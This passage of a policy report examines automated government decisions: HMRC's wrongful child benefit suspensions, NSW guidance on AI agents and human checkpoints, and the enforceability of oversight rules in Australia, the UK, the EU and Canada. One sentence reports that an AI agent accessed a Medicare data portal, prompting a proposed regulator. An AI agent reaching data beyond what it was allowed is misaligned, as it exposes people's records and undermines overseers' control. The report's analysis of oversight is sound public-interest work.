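The data was often wrong about who had left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also included unused airline bookings. In Northern Ireland, the system wrongly identified residents as emigrants after short trips through Dublin Airport, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

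HMRC suspended the payments of more than 8,000 eligible people without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The Detail reports that about 13,700 families, out of around 23,800, had their payments wrongly suspended. On the lower count, at least a third of the enquiries led to a wrongful suspension.

HMRC then changed the process to give people one month to respond before it stopped their payments (Pie's *HMRC Reviews Suspension Of 23,500 Child Benefit Claims* quotes its statement). It also promised to compare the travel data with payroll records, which is sensible because a parent still paid by a UK employer probably hasn't emigrated.

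A month's delay in stopping payments costs fairly little. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) puts spending on Child Benefit at £13.3 billion for 6.9 million families in 2024–25, or about £160 a month each. Even if none of the 23,794 families in the first rollout were eligible, paying them for another month would therefore cost about £3.8 million. HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million.

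The weakness is that some people won't reply, perhaps because they have moved house, are in hospital, or don't understand the letter. If the agency treats silence as proof, it repeats part of what went wrong with Robodebt. When someone doesn't reply, an official should check other records before stopping the money. The design also works only when the government plans to take something away, because someone waiting for a first payment gains nothing from a longer wait.

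Agencies can combine these designs. Suppose one wrote to all 237,500 people before taking their money, and 10% objected. It would need between six and seven full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each objection, and one more person to check monthly samples of the other cases. That is far fewer than 71, and the people who objected would get a real hearing. The agency would still need legal authority to act against people who didn't reply if no official had considered their cases.

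### The New South Wales guidance on AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software, instead of only answering questions. An agent handling a rent subsidy application might read the form, ask for a missing payslip, calculate the applicant's income, record a refusal and send the letter. Agents could automate much more of an official's job than a program that only calculates income.

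Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance*, published in October 2025, advises government agencies on using AI agents but isn't mandatory. Each agent should have a named owner who decides which steps the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are "human-only". The owner should also make sure the agent can't change these limits. Digital NSW recommends starting with low-risk pilots that give the agent little autonomy. It also advises agencies to keep records that can explain a disputed result, and to test whether staff can take over and undo the agent's work.

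These are good precautions, but the guidance doesn't identify any decisions that must stay human-only and leaves that choice to the owner. A table comparing agents with simpler tools describes approval checkpoints for autonomous agents as "optional" and has the owner monitor anomalies instead. Digital NSW notes in its pilot checklist that higher autonomy can increase both return on investment and risk. An owner under pressure to show savings therefore has a reason to remove a checkpoint.

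A ten-item checklist also helps teams decide whether a task suits an agent. Its items include high volume, unpredictable steps and data that changes often, and the more items a team ticks, the stronger the case for an autonomous agent. No item covers whether the agent would affect somebody's rights, which the state's risk assessment, the AIAF, is supposed to address. The Lismore App reports that agencies must assess agent projects under the AIAF and send high-risk ones to the AI Review Committee for advice.

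Digital NSW suggests that one person should normally own no more than three to five agents. This does little to limit how many decisions the owner has to oversee, because a single agent could handle all 6,400 decisions in the earlier example.

When Digital NSW published the guidance, the state's Ethics Policy still required AI-based decisions to be "always subject to human review and intervention". If "review" means that a person considers each decision before it takes effect, an agent must have approval checkpoints to comply. On a weaker reading, an agent without them could comply as long as its owner could reverse its actions and a refused tenant could ask an official to reconsider.

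The conflict matters less now that the national principles have replaced the Ethics Policy. Their only standard here is that human oversight "should be enabled", which an owner watching for anomalies arguably meets. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that federal guidance for agents calls for either human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person normally approves an action, or human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person monitors the agent and can step in.

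### Costs that savings claims leave out

An agency claiming savings usually compares the staff time or public money it expects to save with the cost of the new system. Both are easier to estimate before launch than the cost of mistakes. HMRC initially assumed that its travel data would save £128 million in 2025–26. It later estimated £60 million, less than half as much, partly because it stopped opening new enquiries in October to fix the problems. The £60 million is a gross figure that doesn't subtract the cost of running the scheme.

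HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants during the first rollout, almost one for every enquiry. It estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent, well above the 3:1 that the UK government usually expects from work on fraud and error. But a ratio like this normally leaves out what people lose when the agency is wrong. A parent who borrowed money for groceries and spent a day finding school letters has still been harmed, even if HMRC later restored every missed payment.

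Some costs of wrong decisions also fall on other public bodies. If a housing department wrongly refuses a subsidy, a tribunal may hear the appeal, a legal aid lawyer may prepare it, and a homelessness service may help the tenant in the meantime. The department can then report a saving while the government as a whole spends more. Repayments can cost even more. Robodebt was meant to save money, but its refunds and settlements may reach $1.41 billion.

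Human checking is easier to justify when mistakes are expensive. In the earlier example, a five-minute check of 1.6 million decisions cost $8.5 million a year. If 1% of the decisions were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, they would correct 8,000 mistakes. Assuming the reviewers didn't introduce new mistakes, the check would pay for itself if each corrected mistake would otherwise have cost the government and the person affected about $1,070 in total. The check would be hard to justify for a $20 late fee, but quite easy to justify for a refusal that could cause a family to lose its home.

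The financial cost of lost trust is harder to estimate. In a survey of Chaney's electorate, more than 80% of 761 respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. People who chose to answer an MP's survey on this topic may be more worried than most. But distrust can reduce the savings from automation, because people who don't believe a letter are more likely to call, ask for a review or not apply at all.

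One of Chaney's constituents suggested an annual public report on how well the technology works and whether it has delivered the promised savings. To be useful, the report would need to subtract the cost of refunds, reviews, extra calls and compensation from the gross savings, and show how long people waited for a correction.

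## Whether the rule can be enforced

A human check is easy to cut when money is short. Suppose the New South Wales housing department lets an AI model refuse rent subsidies with no official involved, even though the government promised that this wouldn't happen. No statute sets a penalty for breaking that promise. A tenant who wanted the decision set aside would have to find something else wrong with it, because a breach of an ethics policy isn't enough.

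### Who has to follow the policy

The promise and the ethics principles were instructions from the government to its own staff. A circular that Digital NSW identifies as DCS-2024-04 made the principles mandatory for state agencies, and the AI Operational Policy that replaced them in August 2026 is also mandatory for those agencies. Gliddon reports that the policy applies to agency heads, executives and anyone responsible for using, approving or checking AI systems, but it isn't mandatory for councils, universities or outside suppliers.

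Leaving out councils creates a large gap, because they ran 77 of the 275 automated systems on the NSW Ombudsman's list. Some of those systems would not count as AI. But if a council used AI to refuse somebody a permit, that person could not rely on the state policy unless the council had chosen to follow it.

An agency can write the policy's requirements into its contract with a supplier. But the tenant isn't a party to that contract, so she would normally depend on the department to enforce it, and a department that is happy with the software has little reason to do so. Independent bodies can also adopt the principles voluntarily, as the NSW Ombudsman did for all its staff, but the Ombudsman can change that policy without asking anyone outside the office.

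Public servants who ignore a mandatory policy may face discipline, as they may for breaking other workplace rules. Discipline could work against one official who pastes a tenant's file into an unapproved chatbot. It is much less likely to work when the department's executives approved the system, because they would have to discipline themselves.

### Whether a tenant could rely on the promise in court

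Judicial review covers only whether a decision was lawful, and breaking a policy is not normally a legal error in itself. An Australian court may intervene if an agency promises to follow a procedure and then departs from it without warning, but only if this causes someone actual unfairness.

In *Re Minister for Immigration; Ex parte Lam* (2003), the immigration department was considering whether to cancel a man's visa. It told him it wanted to contact the people caring for his children, but did not do so before the minister cancelled the visa. He challenged the cancellation in the High Court and lost, because he could not show that the broken assurance had stopped him from putting any information forward.

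The tenant might have a stronger case if she could show that she would have explained her overtime had she known that no official would read her payslips. Even then, winning would usually get her a new decision, not the subsidy. English courts sometimes enforce the promise itself. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular home for life. Australian courts have not done the same.

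She would have a stronger case if the housing statute required an official to be satisfied about her circumstances and no official was. The Ombudsman's most serious finding against Revenue NSW rested on such a requirement in the Fines Act. The milder finding, that the agency's later sign-off process was "wrong", came under the Ombudsman Act, which doesn't require proof that the conduct was unlawful. Neither finding depended on the ethics principles, which the government published in 2020, after Revenue NSW had added the sign-off.

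The principles could still help with a complaint to the Ombudsman. If a government promises "a quick and efficient review" and one of its agencies builds a system with no way to change a result, the agency would find it hard to argue that it acted reasonably. But the Ombudsman could only recommend improvements.

### What auditors have found

Departments report on their own compliance with the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF), and the state's digital agency collates the reports. Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) gives the purpose as tracking progress and identifying problems where departments need support. Self-reporting is a reasonable way to help a department that is struggling with the forms, but it would do little to catch one that doesn't want to comply.

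The Audit Office of NSW, which is independent and reports to Parliament, found in a 2026 audit that only half of the ten agencies examined had a formal AI strategy and only half had their own AI policy (IDM). The others were still drafting a policy or relied on the state's ethics principles, which the government has since replaced. The auditors wrote that governance was "not keeping pace" with agencies' adoption of AI (quoted in Inside State Government, *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*). An earlier audit had warned that the statewide rules might be too general for agencies making more advanced use of AI (iTnews).

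The audit of Revenue NSW gives an example of a breach. Cyber Daily reports that the agency's model for predicting which people with unpaid fines are vulnerable was 97% accurate in July 2021 but only 83% accurate in April 2025. For the database of 500,000 people described in the 2020 strategy, that drop would increase the number of wrong predictions from about 15,000 to 85,000. The Ethics Policy called for agencies to monitor AI against "explicit standards for performance", but Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so the auditors could not tell whether the agency considered 83% acceptable.

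The auditor only suggested that Revenue NSW reassess its tools against the state's AI framework (iTnews). The audit usefully made the problem public and probably embarrassed the agency, but it gave nothing to vulnerable people whom the model had missed.

These findings concern strategies, registers and accuracy. To check the promise itself, an auditor would have to sample decisions that affected people and establish who made each one, what they read and whether they could have decided differently.

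A New South Wales parliamentary inquiry recommended stronger central oversight, including a chief AI officer for the state and others within departments, an Office of AI, a review of gaps in regulation, and a permanent register of automated decision-making systems (iTnews, *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*). The government set up the Office for AI more than a year later, initially for two years (iTnews).

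The Office has to help agencies adopt AI and apply the AIAF across government. One team can do both, and agencies may be more willing to ask for advice from people who want their projects to succeed. But a body that promotes AI is poorly placed to police it. The online platform where agencies now register their AI also covers less than the register the inquiry wanted, because the Operational Policy excludes software that only follows fixed rules. The platform would probably not have included the program that issued the garnishee orders.

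### Kate Chaney's bill

The federal government's existing rules have similar weaknesses. Chaney, the independent MP who proposed new rules in a policy paper, points out that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions has existed since 2007 but is voluntary. The federal AI policy is mandatory for agencies, but it isn't a statute and doesn't cover automation without AI. Chaney also cites research suggesting that some agencies don't comply with it.

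On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which would implement the two Robodebt recommendations on automation. In a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but not carried them out.

The bill would cover "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies, according to the machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks Parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, tell the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. It would not give agencies any new power to automate.

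Chaney's paper, on which the bill is based, defines automated decision-making as any decision that an automated process makes or materially influences, whether the software uses AI or fixed rules. That definition would include both Robodebt and the aged care tool. A use could be high-risk if it significantly affects someone's rights, such as by cancelling a welfare payment, if it is very complex, or if it has little human oversight. Because of the last factor, removing the official from a fixed-rule system would make stricter rules more likely to apply, whereas under the New South Wales policy it might let an agency escape the rules.

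The paper proposes that, for high-risk uses, a person should have to check each automated decision and be allowed to change it. OPAX's summary describes a requirement for "human override capability", which could mean less, since officials may be able to override decisions but have no time to do so. Nearly 85% of respondents to Chaney's survey wanted human oversight of all decisions, so restricting it to high-risk ones is already a compromise to limit cost.

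A similar question arises about review. The paper calls for a quick internal review of high-risk decisions, followed by an external review in which the reviewer can remake the decision without the software. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement issued with the bill, Kate Chaney MP promises "a fast, genuine right to review". However, the summary mentions preserving the existing routes to review, which would not help much in aged care.

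The Commonwealth Ombudsman would be able to review and audit automated systems and would oversee a public register of them. Chaney considers independent oversight one of the most important parts of the framework, because Robodebt was already unlawful and nobody stopped it. This is right, so the bill's ban on unlawful automation would add little without the audits. The Ombudsman would need enough staff to do them.

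A statute also has to specify what happens to a decision when an agency breaks the rules. In *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998), the High Court held that breaching a statutory requirement makes an official act invalid only if Parliament intended that result. If an agency refused 50,000 people after skipping the risk assessment, a court might conclude that Parliament did not mean to undo every refusal, though it could still declare that the agency had acted unlawfully. Parliament could avoid years of argument by setting out which breaches make a decision invalid, such as automating a discretion without permission, and which only require the agency to correct its process.

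### The Attorney-General's framework

The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it is working on a bill of its own, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. Chaney's bill can't pass without the government's support because the government has a majority in the House of Representatives.

In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, the job of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists the framework among five AI safety priorities, alongside measures on workplace safety, personal data, retail pricing and safer product design. The stated aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making".

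By then three years had passed since the Robodebt royal commission reported, and a year and a half since the Attorney-General's Department finished its public consultation. The consultation had already asked detailed questions, including when to notify people, how they should be able to challenge a decision, whether to exempt some uses, and whether safeguards should depend on risk. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) responds to these questions.

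In September a spokesperson for Rowland said the department was still consulting widely to make sure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". The department has some good reasons to be careful. The same law might have to cover tax assessments, visas, disability support and environmental approvals, and a careless definition could require an official to check every routine Medicare rebate. Agencies would also need time to find old systems that nobody has recorded. Chaney was not persuaded, and cited the bill as proof that such a law could be written.

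The government has legislated on automation more quickly in another case. It introduced its disability insurance bill, with provisions allowing more automated decisions, on 14 May 2026, and Parliament passed it about three months later, in August. The bill was simpler than a law for every agency in that it covered only one program, but the general safeguards were still unfinished after three years.

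In November, the government also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). That regulator might not deal with a fixed-rule program that refuses someone a payment, so it is no substitute for the Attorney-General's framework.

### How other governments enforce their rules

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is also an instruction to departments, but it comes from the Treasury Board, which oversees their spending and management. If a department breaches it, the consequences can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. This gives ministers real influence over a department, but gives an applicant much less, because a breach doesn't automatically cancel the decision about them. They would have to ask a court to find the decision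 unfair or unreasonable, and might cite the breach as part of their argument.

In the EU, the limit on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly as law. A person can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for harm. The authority can order an agency to stop a particular use of someone's data, and each country decides whether its authority can also fine public bodies. In 2021, the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. That case was about data and discrimination, not Article 22, but a New South Wales agency that broke an ethics principle would face nothing comparable.

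Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and protects the person affected, or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. The change would matter less to governments, which mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

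The AI Act's duties on human oversight of high-risk systems, like its right to an explanation, could be delayed until December 2027.

The UK has changed its law more. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made from February 2026 onward (Erskine-Fox). The general ban now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. So a British council could let software refuse a rent subsidy based on payslips, but a decision about a disability benefit that depends on medical records would still fall under the general ban.

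Organisations must tell people about automated decisions, let them put their case, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the result, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the UK's data regulator to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026)).

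The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. It also thought the government was missing a chance to improve the safeguards. *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025), an article in Civil Service World, called the old ban an "imperfect backstop" but still objected to weakening it while government was automating more.

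The old ban on decisions made by software alone was imperfect, especially for government, because a law could already authorise such decisions. The change is still significant, because a department used to have to show that it was allowed to decide without an official, whereas now a tenant has to ask for an official after the software has refused her.

Ministers also resisted a separate law for the public sector. Lord Tim Clement-Jones introduced a bill in September 2024 to increase scrutiny of algorithms in government, but Computer Weekly reports that the government had "reservations". It argued that its own data reforms and the existing standard for publishing information about algorithms were enough. But those reforms loosened the ban, and publishing information about an algorithm doesn't let anyone change a decision.

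### Policy or statute

Policy is easier to correct than legislation. New South Wales cut the time needed for its AI risk assessment from days to under half an hour without amending an Act, and it could add questions about generative AI as the technology spread. If an Act had contained all the questions in the old workbook, agencies might have had to keep using it for years after recognising that it was too long.

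In August 2026, the government weakened the rule on human oversight from "must always" to "should be enabled" without needing a vote in Parliament. The old web address of the Ethics Policy now leads to Digital NSW's page on the Operational Policy.

A statute can change too, as the UK's did, but British ministers had to introduce a bill and defend it, and the Public Law Project could object before it passed. The Act also lets the minister use regulations to vary the required safeguards and specify which decisions count as significant. This makes the law quicker to update but less dependable for the person affected by a decision.

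A government could put the protections that people rely on in an Act and keep the risk questionnaire, technical tests and reporting forms in policy. Those protections are notice, reasons, a reviewer who can replace the result, and an official's decision wherever the law allows discretion. The Act would need to cover fixed-rule systems and councils, and set out the consequences of a breach. It would take longer to write than a circular, but the tenant could rely on it in court.

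### Whether a statute would allow more automation than it prevents

Some supporters of keeping humans in these decisions have reason to be wary of legislation. As the Revenue NSW case showed, a statute that leaves a decision to an official and doesn't mention computers can already make full automation unlawful. This limit is accidental but quite strong. A law that sets conditions for automating such decisions also makes the automation lawful once an agency meets those conditions. If the conditions are weak, people may lose more than they gain.

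The disability insurance law is the clearest example. Its explanatory memorandum used the term "evaluative determination" for the discretionary decisions that computers could make, iTnews reports. Edward Santow, chair of the New South Wales AI Review Committee and co-director of the Human Technology Institute, argued that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. Critics at UTS accepted that people aren't always better than machines at making decisions, but objected that the bill removed many of the protections that apply when a person decides while letting computers make more decisions.

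The accidental limit works only if somebody enforces it, and for three years nobody enforced it at Revenue NSW. Agencies that ask Parliament for express permission should at least expect to include transparency requirements and safeguards, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). But this is drafting advice, and Parliament can still pass a bill with weak safeguards or none.

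The danger is smaller with a law like Chaney's, which wouldn't permit any automation itself and would restrict what other laws permit. But its general rule against automating discretionary judgements has exceptions. If one of them covers any automation that another Act expressly allows, the disability insurance agency could carry on as before, and other agencies would ask for similar provisions in their own Acts. Parliament could also override the general rule with a later Act, since one Parliament can't bind the next.

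A general law could still make it harder to create such exceptions quietly. It could require an agency seeking one to publish the decisions it wants to automate, explain why an official can't make them, and preserve an official's power to replace the result. Parliament might grant the exception anyway, but its members would be voting on a specific decision, such as whether software may judge how much help a disabled person needs to wash and dress, rather than on a phrase like "evaluative determination".
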